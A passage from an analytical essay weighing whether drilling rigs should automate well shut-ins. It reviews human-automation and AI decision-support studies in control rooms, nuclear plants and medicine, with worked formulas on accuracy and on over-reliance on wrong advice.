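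The algorithm's clearest advantage was consistency. The second and third rounds were identical, and the algorithm made the same decisions in both. One participant scored 79% in the second round and 21% in the third. Only two people steered nearly the same path twice, and their scores were much lower than the algorithm's. An automatic shut-in would be similarly consistent, which makes it easier to test, but it would also repeat the same mistake on every rig with the same fault.

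The contest doesn't show that drillers should automate the decision to close a well. The participants were trying to maximise the value of an imaginary well and made no safety decisions. They had about six minutes to make up to 14 steering decisions on an unfamiliar phone app, and knowing more geology than the algorithm wouldn't have helped them. They could see the uncertainty in the geology and the likely score of a planned path, but they got no advice from the algorithm.

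A less drastic alternative is to keep human judgement but stop the machine from influencing it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, have a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without advice. If people are right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent, then

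accuracy = ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right, and where only the AI is right. In the last two cases, the second person must also choose correctly. With people who are right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time, the method is right 92.8% of the time, more often than either alone.

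To test the method, Berger and colleagues recombined more than 41,000 existing judgements from 10 datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. In all ten, the method was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases, the total gains were about three times the total losses. The two would roughly cancel out if an error did three times as much harm in the cases that the AI got wrong.

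Both results come from how people settle disagreements. People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, and switched to a correct AI answer only 34% of the time. The second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with a correct AI 71% of the time but rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. People and the AI evidently tended to go wrong on the same cases, whereas the formula assumes their errors are independent. A driller and a supervisor who read the same faulty flow meter would also tend to make the same errors.

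The method needed a second person in 22 to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and a kicking well keeps flowing while the crew finds one. The method could be adapted to close the well automatically whenever the driller and the software disagree, leaving people to resolve the disagreement afterwards. This would cause more false shut-ins. Berger and colleagues did not test this adaptation, and none of their datasets involved an emergency.

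In air traffic control, DLR, the German Aerospace Center, has tested a different way to divide the work. It built a digital controller that performs some tasks itself and coordinates with a human controller on who does what. The software takes over routine work so that people can concentrate on complicated decisions, which is almost the reverse of automating the emergency. In simulations, human controllers paired with it handled up to 25% more traffic than the current maximum for a sector, according to DLR's figures in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*. The article gives no error rates or number of participants. The higher traffic also creates a new danger, because a breakdown could leave one person handling more aircraft than the limit allows, for example 50 in a sector limited to 40.

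### When the automation fails

That danger is the main objection to automating the urgent step. Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues analysed 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation. A system ranks higher if it does more of the work at any of four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) or takes on a later stage. They then measured how closely performance followed that ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1.

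| With a higher degree of automation | Average correlation | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after it breaks down | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Reported workload | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 0.05 |

Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The harm seemed most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. An automatic shut-in goes well beyond that, because it also closes the well. If it stops working, a driller who has come to rely on it may not have been following the flow closely and may not have closed a well by hand for years.

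However, the meta-analysis doesn't settle the matter for drilling. It defines failure as a complete breakdown after which people do the task by hand, so its results don't cover a system that shuts in a sound well or silently misses a kick. A program that recommends "shut in now" is also choosing an action, so supporters of automation can reply that recommendations carry some of the same risk without closing the well any faster.

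Researchers also dispute whether the effect applies to experienced crews. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find it among expert operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment was not a proper test.

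BP used autonomous drilling with managed pressure on a deepwater well in October 2025, and one of its managers said in JPT's *BP Optimizing on the Go Using Automated Drilling Through MPD* that the eventual goal is "full closed-loop automation". But Endsley, whose research on situation awareness Onnasch and Wickens draw on, says in JPT's *Drilling automation* that systems "are never fully autonomous" and that people must be able to oversee them.

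Researchers at NORCE, a Norwegian research institute, have proposed Safe Mode Management, a way to make the failures of autonomous systems less abrupt. NORCE's Rodica Mihai describes it in an interview with Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, about a 2026 article. When an autonomous system meets a situation it can't handle, it puts the operation into a temporary safe state before handing over control. This gives the driller time to work out what has happened, instead of having to take over an unsolved problem while the rig is still moving.

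Entering a safe state is a sensible response to a sudden breakdown, but it works only if the system detects the problem. Software that confidently mistakes a kick for a mud transfer won't enter one. As a partial remedy, Mihai suggests automatically detecting when systems from different suppliers assess the same situation differently, and alerting the operator. She also wants operators to see what the system is doing and how uncertain it is, without so much information that they lose the overall picture. The NORCE article illustrates these problems with three "what if" scenarios, including one in which a driller can't intervene in time because the system's decisions rest on uncertain data that the driller can't see. These are thought experiments, so they don't show how much time a safe state would give a real driller or how well the driller would use it.

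Shutting in a well also makes it safe only for a limited time. Closing the preventer stops the flow, but gas in the mud keeps rising. Because the gas has almost no room to expand in the closed well, it keeps much of its pressure as it rises, which increases the pressure throughout the well. If the gas rises 300 metres in an hour through mud of 1,500 kilograms per cubic metre, the increase can reach about 4.4 megapascals, which may be enough to fracture the rock. The driller who takes over from the software has more time than before the shut-in, but must still work out the state of the well and start controlling the pressure before the rock fractures.

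## Whether control-room operators with support act faster and correctly

Control-room simulators are well suited to testing whether good advice lets people decide sooner without making more errors, because researchers choose the fault and can score an operator's diagnosis as well as time it. Field tests on drilling rigs rarely allow this, but a plant operator's job is much like a driller's. Both see a few readings drift, hear alarms that several faults could explain, and have to find the cause before the process becomes dangerous.

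### Alarms announced in advance

In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues tested a mild form of support called Early Warning. It is an alert that lists the alarms about to sound and the seconds left until each one, but doesn't name a cause or recommend an action.

Sixty-one chemical engineering students monitored a simulated depropaniser, a distillation tower that separates propane and similar light hydrocarbons from butane and heavier ones. Each student diagnosed two scored faults with Early Warning and two without it. They watched 23 readings, eight of them with alarms, while a fault such as a weakening pump or a loss of feed developed. They could click on a reading to see its recent trend, and they chose their diagnosis from a list. The right cause scored one point, and a wrong cause in the right part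 of the plant scored half. The clock ran from the start of the scenario until they submitted the diagnosis.

Participants took an average of 124 seconds to make a diagnosis with Early Warning and 144 seconds without it (p = 0.03, after the researchers removed six unusually slow diagnoses). Their average score was 0.65 with the warnings and 0.70 without them. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.17), but the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss. Treating the diagnoses as independent gives a 95% interval from a loss of about 0.16 points to a gain of 0.05.

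Participants with Early Warning saved time almost entirely by starting sooner, because it alerted them an average of 28 seconds before each alarm. For example, when the pump weakened, the warning appeared after 10 seconds and the first alarm sounded after 24. Participants with the warnings diagnosed this fault 143 seconds after the first warning, and those without them took 150 seconds from the alarm. Once alerted, both groups apparently thought for about the same length of time. Proponents can fairly welcome this saving, because operators need not check less to achieve it. In a well taking in three barrels a minute, acting 20 seconds sooner would keep out one barrel.

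An earlier diagnosis may still be worse, because the operator has seen less of the fault develop. For the weakening pump, the average score fell from 0.73 to 0.60, the largest drop among the four scored faults, although this too could be chance (p = 0.07). Adhitya and colleagues suggest instead that accuracy didn't improve because participants got the same information and reasoned about it the same way.

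The researchers also compared the 21 participants with the highest total scores and the 20 with the lowest. The high scorers averaged 0.94 with or without the warnings, while the low scorers fell from 0.46 to 0.29 with them. This comparison can't establish that early alarms are safe for competent operators and bad for weak ones, because the researchers formed the groups after seeing the results, and anyone with at least 3.5 points out of 4 had almost no room to get worse. According to the click records, the low scorers opened about a third fewer trends with Early Warning (3.8 per fault instead of 5.8). A larger share of those trends was relevant to the fault, so the warnings directed their attention, but these participants may also have stopped looking too soon.

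More than three-quarters of the participants rated the predictions as helpful. The predictions did make them faster, but their ratings are weak evidence of any effect on accuracy.

### The formaldehyde plant

A research programme based mainly in Turin and Dublin tested more ambitious support, an AI that names the fault and recommends what to do. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the full experiment. The 92 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few doctoral candidates and professors. They ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The simulator had three screens and 80 possible alarms, including irrelevant ones. The researchers divided the volunteers into four equal groups.

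| Group | Alarm list | Written procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All alarms in white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

After training, everyone worked through the same three scenarios in the same order, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, the automatic control of the methanol tank's pressure fails. Nitrogen normally flows in to replace the methanol that the pump draws out, and the operator has to set that flow by hand before the pressure falls too far. In the second, the main nitrogen supply fails, so the operator has to switch to a slow-starting backup and turn down the pump in the meantime. In the third, a temperature control fails and nobody can fix it from the control room. The operator has to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating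 while a colleague repairs the fault on site and other alarms keep sounding.

At least four papers draw on this experiment, so treating them as independent studies would count the same people several times. Amazu and colleagues compare all four groups, but only on how well participants felt supported. The same team's *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (2024) reports what the researchers noticed while watching the 92 volunteers. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compares 23 people who had on-screen procedures with 25 who also had the AI. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compares two groups of the same sizes.

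These two groups are almost certainly Groups 3 and 4 of the larger experiment. Mietkiewicz and colleagues call them 1 and 2 but label them 3 and 4 in one table, and Amazu and colleagues reprint Mietkiewicz and colleagues' photograph of a participant with the AI as an example of Group 4. The counts don't agree exactly. Splitting 92 people equally into four groups gives 23 per group, not 25, and Abbas and colleagues state a total of 47 for groups that add up to 48.

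### How the AI reached its advice

The main part of the AI is a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities that links the plant's readings, its possible faults, the operator's options and their consequences. The developers built it largely from the physical equations of the process. It detects a fault by looking for readings and settings that rarely occur together. For evidence e₁ to eₙ, it calculates

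conflict = log [ P(e₁) × … × P(eₙ) / P(e₁, …, eₙ) ]

A value above zero means the combination is rarer than if the pieces of evidence were unrelated. Suppose the automatic control is on 95% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 2% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 1.9% of the time. If they coincide only 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 19 and the software flags a conflict. It then looks for a fault, such as a broken control valve, that would explain the combination.

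To recommend an action, the software predicts the state of the process up to ten minutes ahead and chooses the option with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (value of the outcome × its probability)

Mietkiewicz and colleagues put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million, so an option with a 2% chance of an explosion would have an expected loss of $20,000. The diagram can recommend only a range of settings. A second program, trained by trial and error, supplies an exact figure, which the operator sees only if it falls inside that range. In the first scenario, the diagram recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, and the second program suggested 5.6.

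This safeguard catches disagreements between the two programs, but it can't catch a wrong range. The experiment hardly tested the effect of wrong advice, because the researchers didn't plant any. The closest case was in the second scenario, where the AI first attributed the fault to the control valve and then, about ten seconds later, correctly attributed it to the nitrogen supply. Anyone who acted on the first diagnosis probably lost little, since the procedure also started with the valve.

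### Much faster, with similar outcomes

Mietkiewicz and colleagues timed both the switch of the relevant control from automatic to manual and the corrective adjustment, such as setting the nitrogen valve to the right value. These are the average times in seconds for the 21 people in each group whose data they used.

| Scenario | First action, no AI | First action, AI | Correction, no AI | Correction, AI |
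|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pressure control fails | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| 2. Nitrogen supply fails | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| 3. Temperature control fails | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The AI group acted much sooner in the first two scenarios, but chance could explain the difference in time to correction in the first scenario (p = 0.07) and both differences in the third (p = 0.14 and 0.08). Times also varied widely within the AI group. In the first scenario, the standard deviation of the time to first action was 131 seconds, larger than the average, so some people must have acted almost at once while others took several minutes.

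Mietkiewicz and colleagues report what ended each timed interval but not what started it. The AI could display a diagnosis before any alarm sounded, so if timing began at the fault, part of the time saved came from earlier notice, as in the Early Warning experiment. The programme can't separate the effect of earlier notice from that of the diagnosis, because no group got an early alarm without a diagnosis. A fifth group with predicted alarms and no AI would show how much time the recommendation itself saved.

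It is harder to tell how often participants were right, because Mietkiewicz and colleagues grade "overall performance" by how quickly each person cleared the low-pressure alarm compared with everyone else. The fastest quarter counted as optimal, the next quarter as good and the rest as poor, so an operator who cleared the alarm safely but slowly would get the lowest grade. By this measure, the AI group did better in the first two scenarios and no differently in the third.

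Abbas and colleagues come closer to measuring correctness. They compared each participant's settings with those that the operating manual prescribes, and found that the AI group followed the manual more accurately. They also recorded whether each scenario ended in a safe state, air in the methanol tank, an overheated reactor or a plant shutdown, and these outcomes were nearly the same for the two groups. They present these comparisons on a relative scale, so they give no percentage of correct decisions alongside the times.

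Whether the plant reaches a safe state is a better measure of safety than how closely or quickly operators follow the manual. The AI apparently helped people follow the manual more closely and much sooner, but few if any more of them brought the plant to a safe state. One explanation is that the scenarios left enough time for a slow response to succeed. If so, saving those minutes made little difference here but could matter a great deal in a scenario that unfolds faster.

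The AI group's accuracy fell in the third scenario, and participants found the work more demanding. They had to adjust the reactor's cooling constantly while attending to other alarms, and they struggled to follow the recommended values. The support helped least in this scenario, although Abbas and colleagues say it can be particularly useful when many alarms arrive at once. Because the hardest scenario always came last, tiredness may have contributed.

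Abbas and colleagues also measured how far people in the AI group departed from the AI's recommended settings, which they treated as ideal. That is reasonable for faults the developers had modelled in advance, but a participant who rejected a recommendation for a good reason would have scored worse. The team that built the AI also ran the test, and two of its members worked for the company whose software the team had used to build the diagram.

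The experiment also included simpler aids, such as coloured alarms. In the first scenario, people with white alarms rated the help they got in telling priorities apart at 2.8 on average, compared with 4.4 among those who had coloured alarms and the same paper procedures. *Lessons Learnt* reports that the group with white alarms also took longer to respond than the others, and that some of its members began with the procedure for the wrong alarm. It gives no times, so these papers don't show how much of the AI's benefit coloured alarms alone would have provided.

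### Workload and understanding

After each scenario, participants rated their workload on six scales, including mental demand, effort and frustration. Only frustration differed clearly between the two groups, and it was lower with the AI (p = 0.02). If there were no real differences and the six scales were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 26%. The AI group's heart rate was also slightly lower, but the evidence was borderline. Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the AI reduced workload, but their data support a narrower claim, that it made the work less frustrating.

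The researchers measured situation awareness in two ways. Participants rated their own awareness after each scenario, and these ratings didn't differ between the groups. The researchers also asked each participant three questions during the scenario and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The AI group did significantly worse overall on these questions, which fits the sceptics' view that people who receive an answer learn less about the problem.

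But the two groups got their questions at different times. Most participants got them at about the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes. The AI group got its first question as early as the second minute, because the AI had already made a suggestion by then. Participants had spent less time watching the fault develop by that point, so a lower score could be due to the earlier question as well as the AI.

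The wording of the questions also differed. The researchers first asked the other groups which alarm they should verify first and why, but asked the AI group what the AI's advice was about. They then asked the other groups about the cause of the alarm, and the AI group whether the suggestion was clear. Someone in the AI group could understand the tank well and still answer a question about the suggestion box badly, particularly since several participants didn't notice the suggestion straight away.

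The third question asked everyone what would now change in the system and why. Mietkiewicz and colleagues label the three scores monitoring, planning and intervention. If these follow the order of the questions, the AI group also scored lower on this last question, so differences in wording can't explain the whole gap, though timing still might. The finding gives reason to suspect a loss of understanding, but it is weak evidence of how large that loss is. Abbas and colleagues report lower awareness in their results but higher awareness in their abstract.

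A fairer test is hard to design because a group that acts sooner reaches each stage of the work sooner. If researchers question everyone at minute six, the AI group may already have finished the repair. If they question everyone just after the first action, the AI group has had less time to watch. They could randomly assign half of each group to each schedule and check whether the gap between the groups appears under both.

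### How people used the advice

Observations in *Lessons Learnt* help explain why the AI group's times varied so much. Many people preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to follow a procedure properly. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and then stopped using the AI. Some people who followed the AI skipped crucial steps and failed to solve the problem. The measured times therefore include everyone who had access to the AI, whether or not they used it. That is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to install the system, but it probably understates how much time the AI saves someone who follows it.

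Abbas and colleagues also report, from a small selection of participants, that those who knew more about the industry tended to prefer the procedures, while those who knew least favoured the AI. If the pattern holds for professionals, experienced operators may save less time than the students did but also be less exposed to bad advice.

*Lessons Learnt* recommends withholding the AI's suggestion until the operator chooses to see it, and encouraging operators to rely on their own judgement first. Like other designs that put the operator's judgement first, this would lose much of the time operators gain from seeing the suggestion early.

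### Predicting who will fail

Abbas and colleagues also tried to predict from people's behaviour whether they would deal with the alarms successfully. They used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the operator and plant are always in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly. The model estimates the current state from two sets of probabilities:

P(state now | state one step earlier)

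P(observed data | state now)

The data included plant readings, alarms, how many procedures participants opened and how often they used the manual controls. The fitted model had three states and made a new estimate every second. People who failed the third scenario entered one particular state, often well before the failure, and people who succeeded never did. Abbas and colleagues report an accuracy of 95.8%. If that is a percentage of people, it would correspond to 46 out of 48, or 23 out of 24.

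A warning that an operator is about to fail could give a supervisor time to step in. But the researchers identified the failure state by comparing the model's states with outcomes they already knew, so the model needs a test on new operators. The model also uses readings from the reactor. When these show the temperature rising, it needs little information about the operator to predict that the reactor will overheat.

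In the team's simpler analysis, people who recovered the plant sooner also had fewer alarms and less serious consequences. This may be because able participants were both faster and more accurate, or because a quick response kept the problem small. Because the analysis compared different people, it can't show whether any one of them would have made more errors by deciding sooner.

### Choosing a procedure in a nuclear plant

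When a nuclear plant behaves abnormally, its operators have to match the symptoms to the right written procedure, and a wrong choice leads to a series of wrong actions. Hsieh and colleagues (2012) built software that compares the symptoms with a database and filters out irrelevant information. They tested it with 32 graduate students, who had backgrounds similar to new operators' and had passed a qualification test. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, the software cut decision time by 25%, reduced errors by 25% and raised accuracy by 18%.

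This is the most favourable result for decision support, since the students became both faster and more accurate. The summary omits the baseline needed to work out the size of the gain. If errors and accuracy add up to 100%, and both percentages are relative changes, the students went from about 58% right to about 69%, and would still have chosen wrongly almost a third of the time. Mietkiewicz and colleagues point out that the experiment didn't measure situation awareness and that a system based on fixed rules is hard to apply when the situation is uncertain.

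Kang and Lee (2022) designed a system for the first minutes of a nuclear emergency. Abbas and colleagues report that it reduced the number of tasks by 95% in scenario tests. Fewer tasks should save time, but the task count doesn't measure whether operators make the right decisions about the remaining tasks.

Graduate students can reasonably stand in for recruits, but licensed operators know their plant and have practised its emergencies many times. They might gain less from help with finding a procedure, or notice a bad suggestion sooner. Jamieson and Skraaning compared degrees of automation in a nuclear simulator study with expert operators and found no trade-off, which is one reason not to assume that students' results apply to licensed operators.

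### Faster and as accurate, with advice that is always right

The table adds Manzey and colleagues' first life-support experiment for comparison and treats the formaldehyde papers as one study.

| Study | Participants | Support | Was the advice ever wrong? | Effect on time | Effect on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adhitya and colleagues | 61 students | Predicted alarms | No, every predicted alarm in the scored faults sounded | Diagnosis 20 s sooner | Score of 0.65, compared with 0.70 without support; could be chance |
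| Mietkiewicz and colleagues; Abbas and colleagues | 48 people, mostly students | AI diagnosis and recommended actions | Only a first diagnosis that the AI soon replaced | First action 73 to 204 s sooner; not significant in the hardest scenario | Closer to the manual, but similar outcomes |
| Hsieh and colleagues | 32 graduate students | Help with choosing a nuclear procedure | Not stated in the summary | 25% less time | 25% fewer errors |
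| Manzey and colleagues | 56 students | Automated diagnosis | Yes, once, after 18 correct diagnoses | Faster | Almost always right with correct advice; 18 of 42 accepted the wrong diagnosis |

The pattern is encouraging on speed. People with support were faster in all four studies, and none of them found a clear loss of accuracy while the advice was right. For a system that gives wrong advice with probability p, however,

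overall accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy with right advice + p × accuracy with wrong advice

An experiment without wrong advice sets p to zero and measures only the first accuracy. The second could be almost anything.

Even if operators are as accurate with correct advice as they are alone, a system can lower their overall accuracy when some of its advice is wrong. Suppose that operators are right 90% of the time both alone and with correct advice, but only 60% of the time with wrong advice. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, their overall accuracy falls to 87%. To offset the harm from wrong advice, the system has to make operators more accurate when its advice is correct.

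In Manzey and colleagues' study, accuracy was 91% without the aid, and 57% of participants rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis. At those rates, the aid would improve overall accuracy unless it was wrong more than about one time in five. This supports the proponents, although the calculation counts every error equally.

An experiment in which the advice is always right also can't show whether people saved time by skipping checks that mattered, because the best strategy is to accept the advice immediately. In a drilling simulator where a diagnosis of "mud transfer" was always correct, for example, a driller would get the highest score by never doing a flow check. Eye tracking in the formaldehyde experiment showed that people with the AI looked more at its suggestions and less at the procedures, and they opened fewer of the plant's detailed diagrams. This hints that they checked less, but they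 may have skipped only what they didn't need.

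## Whether experts notice that advice is wrong

If experts could always tell wrong advice from right, a system's mistakes would only slow them down. The best evidence on how well they do this comes from medicine, where researchers have recorded how professionals and students respond to wrong advice.

### Two rates

The obvious measure is how often people end up wrong after wrong advice, but it blames the advice for errors they would have made anyway. Suppose a driller has already put a pit gain down to a mud transfer when the software displays "mud transfer". The driller is wrong, but the software didn't change the diagnosis. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a measure that compares people's answers before and after the advice. It counts only cases where following or rejecting the advice decides whether the final answer is right:

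correction rate = wrong first answers put right after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

resistance rate = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Researchers call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. An ideal user scores 100% on both. A driller who accepts every message scores 100% for correction and 0% for resistance, and one who ignores every message scores 0% and 100%. A driller who follows seven messages in ten at random scores 70% and 30%. The two rates add up to 100% for all three drillers, none of whom can tell good advice from bad. A total above 100% suggests that people can tell the difference, or at least sense when their own answer is weak.

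*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical basis. It proposes separating how often people follow advice from how well they tell cases apart.

The two rates leave out wrong advice that confirms a wrong first answer. On a rig, a driller who wrongly suspects a mud transfer but plans a flow check may drop the check when the software gives the same explanation. The rates also require people to answer before they see the advice, but a driller who sees the software's message straight away gives no first answer. People who have committed to an answer are harder to sway, so these experiments probably overstate how well a driller would resist wrong advice.

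Few experiments test whether experts rely appropriately on AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found that 20 used novices.

### Physicians and an assistant that cites its sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians who worked in dermatology. Twenty had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a language-model assistant that cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. The physician marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed the original answer.

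Across the 736 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their correction rate (64.3%) and resistance rate (64.6%) add up to about 129%, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. They still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA contradicted it with a wrong one.

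Both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought the passages supported CORA's answer.

| Physician's view of the cited passages | Correction rate | Resistance rate |
|---|---|---|
| None supports CORA's answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |
| At least one supports it | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

A passage that seemed to support CORA's answer made physicians much more willing to switch to it, whether the answer was right or wrong. With such a passage, they switched in 77% of the cases where switching would correct an error, but they also abandoned a right answer in 65% of the cases where CORA was wrong.

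Trusting a supportive passage was still reasonable. In the 144 cases where a passage seemed supportive and either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right, CORA was right 121 times (84%). Overall, the physicians lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, keeping 61 wrong answers that CORA would have corrected. If they had accepted every answer from CORA, they would have been right about 87.5% of the time.

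These results complicate the sceptics' view that the damage comes from skipped checks, because the physicians had to judge every cited passage before giving a final answer. But CORA had chosen those passages, and Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct. Reading evidence selected by the adviser is a weaker check than looking for evidence independently.

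The researchers did not control which passages looked supportive, so the table shows only an association. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have judged the passages more generously and also switched more readily. The resistance rates rest on few cases, and the 95% interval for the 34.8% figure runs from 17% to 53%. Researchers could separate these explanations by pairing right and wrong answers at random with passages that support them, merely match the topic, or contradict them.

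The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without help or consulted ordinary guidelines, so some of the improvement could have come from reconsidering. The counts suggest that reconsidering alone did little. Physicians made all 110 corrections where CORA was right, and they corrected none of the 44 answers where both they and CORA were wrong. However, those questions may have been harder, and CORA may have steered physicians away from the right answer.

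### How the mix of advice sets the average

Subtracting the experts' unaided accuracy from the earlier formula for overall accuracy gives the system's average effect:

change in accuracy = p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

Here p is now the share of right advice, the gain is the rise in accuracy when the advice is right, and the loss is the fall when it is wrong. The change is zero when

p = loss / (gain + loss)

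If correct advice raises accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 40, the system breaks even when 80% of its advice is right. The figures in the last column of this table are based on the assumption that each error the advice causes does five times as much harm as an error it prevents.

| Share of right advice | Change in accuracy | Change with added errors weighted five times |
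|---|---|---|
| 75% | −2.5 points | −42.5 |
| 80% | 0 | −32.0 |
| 95% | +7.5 points | −0.5 |
| 99% | +9.5 points | +7.9 |

At 95%, the experts are right more often with the system than without it, but the harm from their errors is slightly greater.

The same formula applies to the physicians' results. Their accuracy rose by about 16 points in the 644 of 736 decisions where CORA was right and fell by about 18 points in the other 92. At those rates, CORA would leave overall accuracy unchanged if it were right only 53% of the time. The physicians changed almost five times as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so CORA reduced total harm unless the average new error did about five times as much harm as the average correction prevented.

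The loss was fairly small partly because physicians had less accuracy to lose. On their own, they were right in only 52% of the cases where CORA was wrong, compared with 73% of the others. A system that failed on questions they found easy could reduce their accuracy much more.

The formula also treats the gain and loss as fixed, but the loss may grow as p rises if people check less as a system becomes more accurate. A loss measured with an early version may therefore change after an upgrade.

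A missed kick loses a driller far more time than a needless flow check. In the invented figures used earlier, a flow check takes 15 minutes of rig time and a missed kick takes 10,000. Suppose that over 1,000 pit gains, software saves the crew 600 needless flow checks but causes one missed kick. The crew makes 599 fewer wrong decisions, if each needless check counts as one, but loses 1,000 minutes overall. An accuracy score that counts every decision equally would rate this software highly despite the lost time.

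### Nurses and nursing students

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested an AI that struggled with cases people found easy. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, and 12 licensed nurses, according to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

Each participant reviewed ten patients and rated, from 0 to 10, their concern that each patient would need emergency care. The cases came from real intensive-care records, and every display showed the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Participants saw cases with no AI help, with an AI prediction of the percentage chance of an emergency, with AI annotations that marked relevant data, and with both the prediction and the annotations. They did well if they gave high ratings to emergency patients and low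 ratings to the others.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants distinguished emergencies from patients in no danger 53 to 67% better with the most correct AI predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. Suppose that, without AI, they rated emergencies three points higher than patients in no danger. A 100% decline would eliminate that difference, and a 120% decline would leave emergencies rated 0.6 points lower.

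The figures can't be used in the break-even formula, because they are relative changes in ratings rather than percentage points of accuracy. They also describe the AI's best and worst predictions, so they don't show the average effect of a typical mix of predictions.

Misleading predictions did harm even though the evidence against them was on the screen. Annotations barely helped when shown with a prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar. Annotations shown alone had a similar but weaker effect to that of the predictions. Morey and colleagues conclude that participants didn't reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, and that lack of effort was not the cause. Concern ratings alone can't confirm this, because a participant who ignored the vital signs could give the same rating as one who studied them but deferred to the red bar.

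The results are much stronger evidence about students than about licensed nurses, because students made up 97% of the participants and both accounts combine the two groups' results. The 12 nurses gave about 120 ratings, or roughly 30 for each display if the displays appeared equally often, and only some of those involved misleading predictions. The analysis accounted for clinical experience, but with so few nurses it is unlikely to have given a precise estimate of how well they resist bad predictions.

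### Whether experience protects

AI Frontiers claims that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. An experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* is a more direct test than the nursing study. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and showed them suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which made the supposed AI seem reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

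| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested its staff only with a working system would have learned little about who could cope with a faulty one. More experienced radiologists did considerably better when the suggestions were wrong, but even the very experienced ones got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The experiment had no unaided readings for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between the columns comes from right suggestions helping and how much from wrong ones misleading.

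Training also appeared to protect against automation bias among the 20 radiology residents in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, with an odds ratio of 0.09 for a higher training level. At that ratio, if half the junior residents gave in to the bias in a given case, about 8% of the senior ones would. An effect this large in so small a group needs confirmation, and the residents judged written descriptions instead of images.

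Experienced people may resist wrong advice because they resist advice in general. Wolczynski and colleagues cite earlier work in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

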